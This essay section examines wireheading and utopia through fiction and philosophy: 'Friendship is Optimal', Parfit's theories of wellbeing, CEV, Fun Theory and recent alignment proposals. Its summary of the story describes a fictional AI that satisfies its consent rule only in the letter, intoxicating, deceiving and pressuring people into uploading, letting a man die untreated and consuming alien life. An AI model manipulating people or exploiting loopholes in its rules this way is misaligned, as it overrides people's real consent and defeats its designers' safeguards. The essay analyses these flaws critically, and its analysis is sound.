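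*31 Laws of Fun* contains a milder proposal that the aliens could have made. Yudkowsky observes that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a very skilled lover can give pleasure in thirty minutes. One remedy is to correct the imbalance, so that touching a hot stove would still cause a blister but looking away for two seconds would never put someone in a wheelchair for life. The other is to abolish pain, as the Super Happy People want to. Yudkowsky leaves open which would be better in reality. If the aliens had offered only to correct the imbalance, most of the crew's objections would have lost their force, and the children would have been spared the worst pain.

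He wrote two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change. In the other, which he labelled the true ending, the crew blow up a star to cut the aliens off from the rest of humanity, killing billions of people who live around it. The people whom the aliens changed would have been glad of it afterwards, but their gladness would not show that the change was right, for the same reason that the altered singer's request for a wire doesn't justify providing one. Someone can reject that evidence and still doubt that keeping pain is worth billions of lives.

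### How the ponies get people to say yes

Like Peer in *Permutation City* and the citizens of the Culture, nearly all the humans in "Friendship is Optimal" are content with their lives. The story, by a writer who calls himself Iceman, is based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, a games studio head named Hanna builds an AI to manage an online game for the toy company Hasbro. The AI takes the form of the cartoon's Princess Celestia, and its only goal is to satisfy people's values, always through friendship and ponies.

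Celest-A.I. invents a way to copy a human mind into the game. The process destroys the person's body, but they live on as a pony in a world designed around them. Hanna has forbidden the AI to upload anyone or alter their mind without their spoken or written consent. It also may not coerce people.

Celest-A.I. follows these rules literally. Consent has to be spoken or written, but the rules don't require the person to be sober or to understand what he is agreeing to. Lars, a businessman who despises ponies, drinks a single virtual beer at one of the centres where people can visit the game. He becomes very drunk, apparently because the AI has put alcohol into his blood, and it wins him over while he is in that state. David is lonely and has had no luck with women. He agrees to leave after the AI tells him that women chase "bad boys" and that everyone has lied to him about this all his life.

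Celest-A.I. can also influence people by changing their circumstances. People with essential but unsatisfying jobs are among those who leave, and the world outside deteriorates as they go. Lars finds that his fortune buys less and less. Each departure makes staying worse for everyone else. Similarly, Weijers's participants were more willing to enter an experience machine once their families had entered theirs. None of this counts as coercion under the definition in Celest-A.I.'s programming.

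Lars then has a miserable first month as a pony. He learns that the AI could have changed his brain so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused if he had known about the offer at the start. He asks why the AI didn't lead him to want the change. It stares at him until he realises that the miserable month was its way of persuading him, and he then asks for the change.

This is a cleverer route to altered wants than the singer's seven years of small edits. She agreed to each edit because of a problem she already had, while Lars agrees because of one that the AI let him have. A rule that required informed consent would have saved him from the beer, and might have saved him from the month. It would do less for David, who was sober and may even have believed something true. (TV Tropes notes that Iceman doesn't commit himself on whether it was.)

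Nearly everything Celest-A.I. says fails Carlsmith and Shulman's test, which treats persuasion as suspicious if it would have worked for any message. Celest-A.I. could probably have persuaded David to become a monk, for example. A designer could try to add this test to the rule by forbidding the AI to choose its words for their effect on the answer. But a machine that can predict David's reply to every possible sentence still has to choose which sentence to say. It would be safer to keep the machine out of the conversation. People could get their information from other people, visit the game and come home, and wait a year before deciding. An upload that left the original body asleep for a while would also let them change their minds.

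The consent rule offers some protection. The last man on Earth refuses until he dies, and Celest-A.I. never takes him by force. But the rule doesn't guarantee decent treatment for people who refuse. TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal*, a page of readers' afterthoughts, mentions that the AI lets a man die without medical help while it keeps trying to persuade him. A doctor who treated patients only if they agreed to something else would be coercing them, however she defined coercion.

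### Whether it is a good ending

The essayist Gwern Branwen reports in *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon, that about half of readers saw the story as a utopia and half as a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today". According to TV Tropes, some readers had to be told that the story was supposed to be cosmic horror.

People disagree about the ending partly because they compare it with different things. One defender said he would choose it over the present world because so much of value survives, but added that he didn't think it was the best possible future. People who call it hell may be comparing it with what Hanna could have had if she had left out the ponies.

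The uploaded people are not wireheads. David has to learn magic from scratch, very likely because he values learning things that way. He falls in love with a pony called Butterscotch, and the AI gives her a mind of her own. Nobody ages, and physical suffering is limited to fairly minor pain. People can still be unhappy at times, and the AI lets some of them die if it is convinced that this would satisfy their values, an option Caroline never had. Much of this would pass the tests of Fun Theory, but it fails for people whose values don't fit the setting, such as someone who wants to keep a human body or see the real stars.

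Celest-A.I. does far worse outside the game. It turns the Earth, and then galaxy after galaxy, into computers to run Equestria. It uploads any aliens that fit its definition of "human" and uses the rest as raw material. The ponies will probably never find out. Killing these aliens is the most serious crime in the story, but it is separate from how the ponies live, since a rule that protected all conscious beings would have prevented it without changing Equestria.

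Once the aliens are safe, the remaining objection is to how people got to Equestria, and it applies to some more than to others. If someone had told David everything while he was sober and left him alone for a year, he might well have chosen to go. The AI wronged him by manipulating him but may have given him what he wanted. Lars, who despised ponies, would almost certainly have refused. He is now delighted to spend his days drinking and having sex, but his earlier self never agreed to become the person he is now.

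A post on a forum for the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting, shares the title *Friendship is Optimal* with the story it discusses. The poster argues that most of humanity survives in a recognisable form with its values satisfied, and is absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tries to build a superintelligence, but still wants tighter consent rules and ethical constraints. Iceman's story supports the point about luck. Another programmer accidentally builds an AI that plans to release a plague that fixes every face in something like a smile, and Celest-A.I. destroys it. The story hints that Hanna knew roughly what her own AI would do and thought the alternatives were worse. If she was right, her choice was defensible, but that doesn't excuse accepting consent from people who had been drinking. She could have required sober and informed consent without giving her rivals much of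 a lead.

### What a story can test

Yudkowsky chose to make his AI's forecast of happiness correct, and Williams chose to let two people argue a god-like computer into collapse. Neither plot is evidence about real machines. Stories can't show how likely an outcome is, and the most likely bad outcome may be one that nobody would publish as a story because everyone dies at the start.

These stories can test rules the way a lawyer tests a contract, by looking for the worst thing the wording permits. An example only has to be consistent with the rules to reveal a flaw. Hanna's consent rule permits the beer, and the 107 precautions permit Mars, and these are real flaws in the wording even if no AI ever exploits them. Stories are less reliable for judging whether an outcome is bad, because an author can influence readers by choosing what to show.

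"Failed Utopia #4-2" ends with Stephen vomiting onto the new grass a few minutes after losing his family. *31 Laws of Fun* advises writers to imagine a typical day for someone who has been getting used to utopia, because the first moment of hearing the good news is misleading. The first moment of hearing bad news must be just as misleading. Even a successful future would shock newcomers at first, as Yudkowsky writes in *Eutopia is Scary*. If he had written Stephen's four-hundredth day on Mars, with his new partner beside him and a half-built telescope in the garden, even more readers might have defended the place, but they would not have known any more about whether the AI had the right to put him there.

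Stories also need something to go wrong. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky thinks that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone seems to live the same way, and alien because so much has changed. A novelist can fix the dullness by adding trouble, but then a machine that removes trouble is bound to look like the villain. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this limit, writing that stories can't abolish pain entirely, whatever the merits of doing so in reality, and that stories for human readers can't give people new emotions so that they don't mind being unnecessary. Readers who know painless worlds only from fiction have therefore mostly seen the case against them. A life that is dull to read about may still be good to live, and a life of bliss is the extreme example.

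He does offer writers a way around the problem. Life never becomes boringly easy for characters who can make things difficult for each other. A choir in a perfect world could still disagree about whether to sing the Bach or the Brahms.

Alexander wanted to see something like this from Bostrom. In his *Book review*, he complains that none of the several stories in *Deep Utopia* seems to take place in utopia. One is about a rich man who leaves his fortune to a space heater. The trustees don't know how to benefit an object with no preferences, so they give it an AI, and it slowly becomes superintelligent. A character asks whether they should have let it refuse at the beginning. The story raises a good puzzle about consent, since the heater had no wishes to consult until the trustees changed it, but it doesn't show what anyone does all day in a solved world. When Alexander tried to imagine that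 himself, he came up with sports, communities and rituals, but couldn't see how they would fit together.

His difficulty shows how much Bostrom left undecided, not that such a world would be bad. Anyone who wrote about one of the singer's Thursdays there would have to decide whether the tenor can still turn up late, whether the others are allowed to be annoyed with him, and what the machine does when one of them asks it to remove the annoyance.

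## The theories of wellbeing behind the safeguards

Whether the machine should remove a singer's annoyance at the tenor's lateness depends partly on what makes her life go well. A machine that aimed only to increase her pleasure would remove it at once. One that aimed to satisfy her desires would first find out whether she wanted to become someone who never minds lateness. One that promoted a list of good things, including friendship, might refuse, because friends who can't annoy each other may have less of a friendship.

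Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a person's life goes for that person. This differs from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting.

### Pleasure and desire

Parfit (1984) set out the standard classification of theories of wellbeing in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He divided them into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories.

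The simplest form of hedonism adds up pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. Parfit doubted that pleasures share any distinctive feeling, since quenching a thirst feels nothing like reading a tragedy. He thought all they have in common is that people want them while having them. He built a version of hedonism on this idea, in which one state of mind is better for someone than another if she prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric, so in this version torment was the better state for him. For the same reason, the singer could refuse a wire that clouded her mind, but not one that left it clear and made her prefer bliss to anything else she could feel.

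According to desire theories, a person's wellbeing can depend on facts outside her mind. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that someone who wants to have climbed Everest gets what she wants only if she has climbed it, even if she feels sure that she has. Parfit limited the theory to desires about one's own life. He didn't think his own life would go better if a sick stranger he wished well recovered without his knowing.

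He also asked how to add up desires. Suppose someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The doses give no pleasure, but you always have enough of them. If every fulfilled desire counts, ten years of addiction give you more than 3,600 strong, fulfilled desires, which could easily outweigh your regret at being an addict. The theory would then imply that the first injection made your life better.

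Parfit showed that ignoring every desire a person would rather not have would not repair the desire theory. Someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the agony to stop, but that desire should still count. A CEV machine that simply filtered out unwanted desires would make the same mistake. Parfit preferred to count only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of one. The singer who begs for a second evening on the wire has a strong local desire, but her global preference may still be for a life without the wire.

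Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, proposes a different fix. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only genuine attraction matters for wellbeing. On his view, B-19's 1,500 presses wouldn't by themselves show that the stimulation was good for B-19.

Neither repair covers desires that depend on ignorance. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or leave to be a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what the other lives are like. Someone wired from birth would be in the same position. Idealized desire theories therefore ask what a person would want if she were fully informed. John Rawls made famous a difficult case for these theories, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above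 all to count blades of grass. If she is fully informed, the theories imply that counting grass is the best life for her.

### Lists, human nature and mixtures

Parfit suggests that an objective list of things that are good for someone, whether or not she wants them, might include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty.

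According to perfectionism, things are good for people, and so belong on the list, because they perfect human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of that nature, then knowledge is good for people. This theory works badly in a plastic utopia, where a machine could change human nature.

On hybrid theories, something is good for a person only if it is worthwhile and the person wants or enjoys it. Parfit suggested one at the end of his appendix. Hedonists point out that knowledge and beauty seem worthless to someone who takes no pleasure in them, and conclude that only the pleasure was valuable. Parfit replied that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them, and having them without wanting them, or wanting them without having them, is worth little.

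The boundaries between Parfit's families of theories aren't sharp, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood claims that the most plausible hedonism and the most plausible desire theory are the same theory, because pleasure is the subjective satisfaction of desire. But the families still differ enough to imply different conclusions about wireheading.

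### What each theory implies about the wire

None of these writers gives verdicts on all three routes to wireheading, but the verdicts follow fairly directly from their theories. The table assumes that the wire gives real, permanent pleasure and that the singer would otherwise have a reasonably good life with her choir.

| Theory | Imposed | Chosen | Altered-want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hedonism | Good for her | Good for her | Good for her |
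| Actual desires | Bad for her while she objects | Good for her | Good by her new wants, bad by her old ones |
| Idealized desires | Bad unless she would want it if informed | Good if her wish survives the information | Depends on whether one idealizes the old singer or the new one |
| Objective list | Bad, with lost liberty as a further harm | Bad, though she keeps the good of having decided | Bad, with manipulation as a further harm |
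| Perfectionism | Bad | Bad | Bad, unless the machine has changed her nature too |
| Hybrid | Worth little | Worth little | Worth little |

Under simple hedonism, the verdict is the same in all three cases because how the pleasure came about doesn't matter. Only the desire theories lead to opposite verdicts on different routes to pleasure, and only they have no settled answer about altered desires.

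The table omits a loophole in the hybrid theory. If a good thing benefits people only when they want it, forcing a contented wirehead back to choir practice does her no good, but changing her desires so that she loves choir practice would. A machine that followed this theory might leave the singer alone and change the desires of her neighbour, who has never liked anything except pleasant feelings, until he loved Bach.

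A judgment about what is good for someone also isn't permission to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still accept a strict liberal rule against interfering in other people's lives. The machine therefore isn't entitled to unplug someone because the middle column has "bad for her", or to wire her because the first column has "good for her". But if the builders tell the machine to maximise wellbeing, the theory of wellbeing determines what it does to people.

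### Learning not to want the grapes

People often stop wanting what they can't have, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. They are a problem for desire theories because, on those theories, a person can become better off by giving up on what they wanted.

Some adaptation is healthy. If illness ruined the singer's voice, she would do well to stop longing for solos and take up gardening. But suppose the machine closes the choir because gardeners are easier to please, and she adapts in the same way and ends up equally content. Under a theory that counts only how well her present wants are satisfied, her wellbeing is the same in both cases. Telling her why the choir closed may not change this, since she may no longer care.

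*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes an extreme case of adaptation, in which minor neurosurgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You return to ordinary life with no frustrations, lose any reason to change things, and sink into "a pitiable lethargy". A desire theorist can object that Nozick's machine doesn't really satisfy your desires, because it only simulates a world that matches them. That objection doesn't apply to Forrester's machine, which satisfies your desires by changing them to match the real world.

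To object to a change in people's wants, a desire theorist has to say whether to judge it by the old wants or the new ones. If by the old ones, as Yudkowsky prefers, people should never have given up their childhood wish to be astronauts. If by the new ones, it is better to want what is easy to get, such as an afternoon's woodworking instead of a trip to Mars. The easiest wants to satisfy are those the world already satisfies, so judging by the new wants again supports using the machine.

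Parfit compared lives in which someone would have different preferences by asking how glad they would be of each life. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party, but very glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear*, then staying at home gives him the better evening. This method is sensible for choosing between evenings but disastrous when applied to wireheading. The singer is fairly glad of her choir, but if altered she would be ecstatic about her wire, so the method favours altering her.

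*The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that Nozick's experience machine is as serious a problem for desire theories as for hedonism. One of its questions is, in effect, whether someone who accepts a desire theory should try to acquire a desire to plug in. If she succeeded, plugging in would give her what she wanted.

Forrester considers allowing only changes that make a person's desires more coherent. That would rule out the sudden surgery, but he objects that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, and that Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires. The rule would also be hard to apply to the singer's seven years of small edits.

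His own solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how much its object deserves to be wanted. Ten satisfied desires with a weight of 0.1 are worth 1 point, while three with a weight of 0.8 are worth 2.4, so a contented person can be worse off than a frustrated one. What is fitting can vary between creatures, and dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want. Forrester says this is no longer a pure desire theory, because something other than the singer's wants now has to determine the weights, but he thinks the concession is worth making. It is a large concession for a machine's builders, since whoever sets the weights decides which lives count as good.

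### What CEV presupposes

As Muehlhauser and Williamson noted, CEV is a method for finding out what to do, not a definition of what is good. Yudkowsky writes that its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". CEV still resembles an idealized desire theory, and Muehlhauser and Helm class it with those theories.

This protects CEV from some standard objections. The grass-counting mathematician is a problem for the claim that the good is whatever informed people want, but much less of a problem for the weaker claim that asking informed people is the best available way to decide. Similarly, a jury can convict an innocent man, but this doesn't mean that trials are pointless or that guilt is whatever juries say it is.

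The difference also leaves defenders of CEV unable to say that universal bliss is good by definition if extrapolated humanity asks for it. They would have to admit that the answer might be wrong, and CEV has no way to check except by extrapolating again. Yudkowsky doesn't always distinguish the two ideas. Later in the essay, he says that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer".

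Desire theories also give limited support to distant extrapolation. According to the encyclopedia, a desire theory counts something as good for a person only if she actually wants it. If the singer doesn't want bliss, but a vastly more intelligent version of her would, then giving her bliss satisfies none of her desires. Yudkowsky similarly reduced the force of commands from distant future selves, though his reason was that predictions about them are unreliable.

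Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) takes its goal from people's wants, so it is weakest where a machine can change those wants. It guards against this by starting from people the machine has not altered. That rule concerns how people came to have their wants, and it does not follow from any desire theory alone.

### What Fun Theory presupposes

Fun Theory reads like an objective list theory of wellbeing. The list on LessWrong's reference page includes beauty, pleasure, love, social interaction, learning and challenge, and Yudkowsky was horrified by Peer's carving of table legs even though Peer was delighted with it. But the page defends the list as a description of what humans value, on the grounds that people have no basis for a value system except the one they already have. It also accepts that people may, on reflection, want to drop some of their values, such as bloodlust.

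One of the *31 Laws of Fun* is a warning against filling a utopia with things that people ought to do but don't enjoy, such as singing hymns for ever. This makes the theory look more like a hybrid, since challenge and novelty would belong in a good life only if the person living it could enjoy them.

This leaves it unclear what is wrong with Peer's life. If the list describes what is good for any human mind, he is badly off and doesn't know it. If it only describes what most people now want, their horror reflects their own wishes, and judged by his wishes, Peer is doing very well. Yudkowsky could answer that he doesn't want the future to be full of Peers. That is a good reason for him to oppose such a future, but it has no bearing on Peer's wellbeing.

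Someone who wanted firmer protection could give a machine a fixed list of objective goods. The machine would still count friendship as good for the singer after another machine had erased her wish for friends. But it would also conclude that her neighbour, an informed and cheerful hedonist, was wasting his life. If it acted on this, it would resemble the humanoids of "With Folded Hands", except that it would protect people from more things. Adding autonomy to the list, as some philosophers do, gives the machine a reason to leave the neighbour alone, but someone would still have to decide how much autonomy weighs against the other goods he is missing.

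### What Deep Utopia presupposes

Bostrom doesn't choose a theory of wellbeing, and his five rings make more sense as answers to people who hold different ones. Pleasure satisfies hedonists. Experience texture adds awareness of beauty and truth, which objective-list theories count as good, and activity for its own sake lets people exercise their abilities, as perfectionists want. For desire theorists, artificial purpose gives people desires that a machine can't simply fulfill for them. Sociocultural entanglement adds desires that involve other people, so fulfilling them depends on more than one's own state of mind.

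The match isn't exact, and Bostrom doesn't present the rings this way, but it explains why the book can reassure so many kinds of reader without settling their disagreement. In the passage Hammerton quotes, Bostrom hopes that thinking about extreme conditions will work like a "philosophical particle accelerator", separating values that ordinary life keeps together.

Spreading weight in this way protects against a mistake about any one theory. It doesn't rule out a life of pure pleasure, though, because pleasure always has some weight. Such a life scores badly on the other four rings, but sufficiently intense pleasure could make up for that unless Bostrom capped the first ring's contribution.

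### What a convinced hedonist could accept

Most of the safeguards give hedonists no reason to avoid wireheading. Hedonists think novelty, challenge and contact with reality are good only if they bring pleasure, and wireheading brings more of it. The encyclopedia mentions the "paradox of hedonism", that hedonists get more pleasure by caring about music and friends for their own sake than by aiming at pleasure. Like Nguyen's point about the rock climber, this holds only while pleasure is hard to produce directly.

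A consent rule is easier for the hedonist to accept if her hedonism is only a theory of wellbeing. She can believe that the wire would be good for the singer and also that nobody may force it on the singer. Someone who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most pleasure can't say this so easily. He might oppose force because the threat of it would frighten people. Pearce gives absolute priority to ending suffering, as he explains on HedWeb, and wants to eliminate even disappointment, which is much milder than years of dread. But a machine could avoid causing dread by wiring everyone in one night without warning.

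Pearce suggests that hedonium doesn't appeal to people partly because they expect to lose themselves, so the bliss "wouldn't be me". A hedonist who cares about the singer's wellbeing can agree that turning her into hedonium wouldn't benefit her, because she would no longer be there to enjoy it. But this is no objection for a hedonist who cares only about total wellbeing.

Both kinds of hedonist should worry about error. The machine might mistake craving for pleasure, as researchers did for decades. Hedonists also disagree about how to value pleasure. On Jeremy Bentham's version, which counts only intensity and duration, a barely conscious oyster that lived long enough would have a better life than any human. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures were better in kind, so no length of oyster life would be enough. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine built only to minimise human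 suffering would have reason to kill everyone painlessly. A hedonist who chose the wrong version could therefore ruin the future by her own standards.

She might also be wrong about hedonism. Parfit found it striking that many philosophers had been convinced hedonists and many others were equally convinced that hedonism was a gross mistake. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure that hedonism is true. A year on the wire is worth 100 points if hedonism is true and nothing if it is false, and a year of a very happy ordinary life is worth 85 either way. The wire then has an expected value of 80, so she should prefer the ordinary life. But if the wire is worth 1,000 points a year, its expected value is 800, and she should prefer it despite her doubts. This calculation assumes that one scale can measure value under rival theories, which is controversial.

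The argument for delay is a better reason for caution because it works even with the larger number. Suppose she has a million years to live and could spend the first hundred checking for mistakes. If the wire is as good as she thought, she loses 915 points a year by waiting, or 91,500 over the century. She loses 85 million points if she wires herself permanently and the wire is worthless. Waiting is therefore better if there is more than about a 1 in 900 chance that the wire is worthless and that a century of checking would reveal it. So many philosophers disagree with her that she can hardly put the chance lower than that.

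CEV should appeal to a hedonist for a similar reason. Yudkowsky complained that people who wanted to program a machine with four great moral principles never asked what would happen if they had the principles wrong. He wrote that if some chain of moral reasoning is so clear that anyone with an open mind must accept it, CEV will find it and act on it, though he doubted that such a chain exists. A hedonist who is confident that it does exist, and that it supports hedonism, risks little by letting humanity check her reasoning first. She risks more if she expects prejudice against pleasure to survive the extrapolation, but then she would have to explain how she escaped that prejudice herself.

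All this gives her reasons to wait, to keep the wire removable and to let other people refuse it, but no reason to refuse it for ever herself. If she spent the century checking and found nothing wrong, then by the same arithmetic she should switch it on.

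## Proposals that leave the final goal open

A hedonist who might be wrong has good reason to wait before wireheading herself permanently. Several recent proposals apply similar caution to humanity as a whole. They leave open whether the best future contains wireheading, and would keep people able to notice a mistake and correct it.

### Why a very good future is easy to miss

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote two of them with Fin Moorhouse. The essays argue that humanity could survive the arrival of superintelligence, become extremely rich, and still miss out on most of the value the future could have had.

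MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one humanity could realistically reach if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. They admit that many futures seem far too good to rank below such a coin toss. One example is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others.

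They think even this world could lose most of its value through a flaw its inhabitants don't notice. It might allow people to own digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. It might also rest on a mistake about wellbeing. If knowledge and friendship matter, a universe of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, loses almost everything. But if only experience matters, a universe full of friendship and achievement wastes resources that could have supported happiness machines, so a permanent ban on wireheading is also risky.

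### Multiplying instead of adding

The essays include a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors, each equally likely to take any value in that range, they average 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48.

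Yudkowsky's claim that losing one value could ruin the future has the same structure. If the model's five factors were pleasure, health, safety, equality and people's control over their own lives, universal wireheading might do very well on the first four.

| Future | Pleasure | Health | Safety | Equality | Control | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bliss | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
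| Fairly good at everything | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

A machine that averaged the factors would choose universal bliss, while one that multiplied them would score it about one-ninth as high as the fairly good future. Multiplying would also show the machine where to improve. Raising control from 0.02 to 0.10, perhaps by waking people once a year to ask whether they want to go on, adds less than 0.02 to the average but makes the product five times as large.

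MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication with an example. Someone with money, good health and close friends may suffer from severe depression, and her wellbeing may then be much nearer to the average person's than to that of someone who has everything. This is plausible, and the model gives a reason not to neglect anything that matters. But the model doesn't identify what matters, and the example doesn't show that control belongs among the factors. A hedonist would delete every column except pleasure, and universal bliss would then score 0.99.

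Their other argument for a narrow target is that, on some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the maximum, a society would also have to put nearly all the matter in those galaxies into whatever arrangement produced the most value. For a hedonist, that arrangement is hedonium, so a narrow target can either favour bliss or exclude it, depending on the moral view.

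### Whether people would converge on the good

A narrow target would be no obstacle if everyone ended up aiming at it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would. They argue that people agree today about health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once machines have supplied both, people will pursue what they value in itself, and their goals will diverge. A life designed for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, which is very different from a life designed to satisfy preferences. The essays compare this to two people who set off from the same spot and must still be close together after walking ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

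Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors, but people might choose advisers who shared their convictions, as politicians do. They might also reject conclusions they would reach if they were better informed. The essays give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect any objective moral truths to seem strange, so people might learn them and not care, or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, they see little reason for everyone's reflection to lead to the same conclusion. Even two committed hedonists would share a goal only if they agreed on which of a vast range of possible experiences was best. This is somewhat reassuring about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because it also makes universal agreement on one kind of bliss less likely.

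They are more hopeful about trade. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, the two groups could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different, very specific purpose. Trade also invites threats, because someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to create it unless others met their demands. Taking all this into account, MacAskill expects a surviving humanity to achieve about 5 to 10 per cent of what it could.

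Convergence on the same kind of life might be a loss. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney, compares a world of very diverse, excellent lives with one in which everybody is a copy of the best-off person. Most theories that rank populations by wellbeing rank the world of copies higher. On the Saturation View, each near-duplicate adds less value than the one before, and their total value has an upper limit. If billions of people each chose the same perfect bliss, the resulting future could therefore be poor, even though none of them had chosen badly for herself.

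Elliott Thornley objects that replacing some of the copies with different people makes lives worse and benefits nobody. MacAskill answers that someone who prefers a varied life to a life of one perfect moment repeated also gives up some perfect moments. But nobody lives through all the lives in a world the way that person lives through all the variety she chose. The view also permits wireheading if the pleasures are varied enough.

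### A good place to decide from

Even if nobody yet knows what the best future would contain, people could aim for a society that is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures. MacAskill calls such a society "viatopia", and Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents it as an intermediate stage. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

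MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final state and has a bad record, and with solving urgent problems one by one, which helps little when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list for viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. He also wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, people to be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments to win debates over time.

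Suppose nine in ten people in a country ask for permanent bliss for everyone in it. MacAskill doesn't discuss such a request, but his list suggests an answer. The country could offer people a bliss they were free to leave, while putting off anything irreversible and protecting the remaining tenth's ability to live differently. If the majority still wanted permanent bliss after long reflection, they might get it in one place through a trade that let the others keep their ordinary lives in another.

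David Mathers, commenting on the essay's forum version, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill has a good reply for some of the list, since abundance and peace are useful for reaching almost any goal. The reply is less convincing for the conditions that matter most here, because a hedonist and her opponent can agree that better arguments should win but disagree completely about which arguments are better.

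### Many kinds of flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, published in May 2026, is by researchers from several universities and AI companies, including Morten Kringelbach, who studied hedonic hotspots with Berridge. They compare AI safety research to early psychology, which focused on mental illness and so learned too little about what makes a life go well. In their view, preventing harm still leaves a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". They want AI that is safe and actively supports flourishing.

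The positive alignment proposal describes an AI's possible behaviour as a landscape. Safety rules are hills that keep the AI out of bad valleys, such as manipulation or flattery. Positive alignment adds several good valleys for it to settle into, because good lives differ between people and cultures. The proposal's account of flourishing includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, so a machine that maximised pleasure would miss most of it. The proposal also calls for many separate centres of oversight, so that no single institution's idea of a good life governs everyone.

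The proposal's main protection against paternalism is that people decide for themselves what the AI should help them become. In "consented guidance", a person authorises an AI to hold her to her own higher-order goals. In "technocratic imposition", someone else sets those goals. If the singer had asked her AI to protect her long-term commitments, it could resist her midnight request for a wire. But the proposal also allows for people who want a system that simply follows instructions, so her neighbour could choose one and ask it for bliss.

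If a whole country asked for bliss, an AI whose final goal had been left open would help people examine the request without replacing their idea of a good life with its own. This works while each person decides for themselves. However, the proposal would keep both individuals and communities in control, and the two conflict when nine-tenths of a community want bliss for the other tenth as well. A person's consent could also be sincere without being free if the AI had spent years changing what that person wanted, so the proposal needs some way to check how the person came to give it.

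### A floor that wishes can't lower

In June 2026, Kazeev and Phan published a proposal with fixed limits that apply even to extrapolated wishes. In the floor they describe, the AI's objective is competence, meaning success in solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness only constrain how the AI may pursue that objective.

Exaggerating how well a treatment works might lead a patient to take it more reliably, and an AI that weighed honesty against results would sometimes lie to her. An AI that treated honesty as a constraint would not consider the benefit of the lie. It may still choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does, but it refuses if it can't help without breaking a constraint. Kazeev and Phan allow some persuasion, so an AI may write a sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial.

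Above the floor, they want AI to adapt to people's differing values, such as individualism or collectivism, wherever no external test shows one side to be right. A preference for bliss over striving seems to be such a value. An AI that followed their rules would therefore have to tell the country the truth about permanent bliss and obey its laws, but it could then provide that bliss.

The floor would still prevent the serious mistake of giving people electrodes that produce only craving when the country wanted real enjoyment. Kazeev and Phan want builders to judge an AI by outcomes, not by whether users approve of it, so the electrodes would fail however eagerly people pressed the button. Accuracy would also require the AI to warn people beforehand that the electrodes produce craving without enjoyment.

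Critics might call the floor a set of Western values. Kazeev and Phan answer that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, and that each can be tested against something other than popular opinion. This is a good defence for societies in which people have to look after themselves, but it is weaker for a society whose machines do everything. Someone in a state of bliss doesn't need accurate beliefs to stay in it, and although the machine that maintains her bliss does need them, this gives it no reason to wake her.

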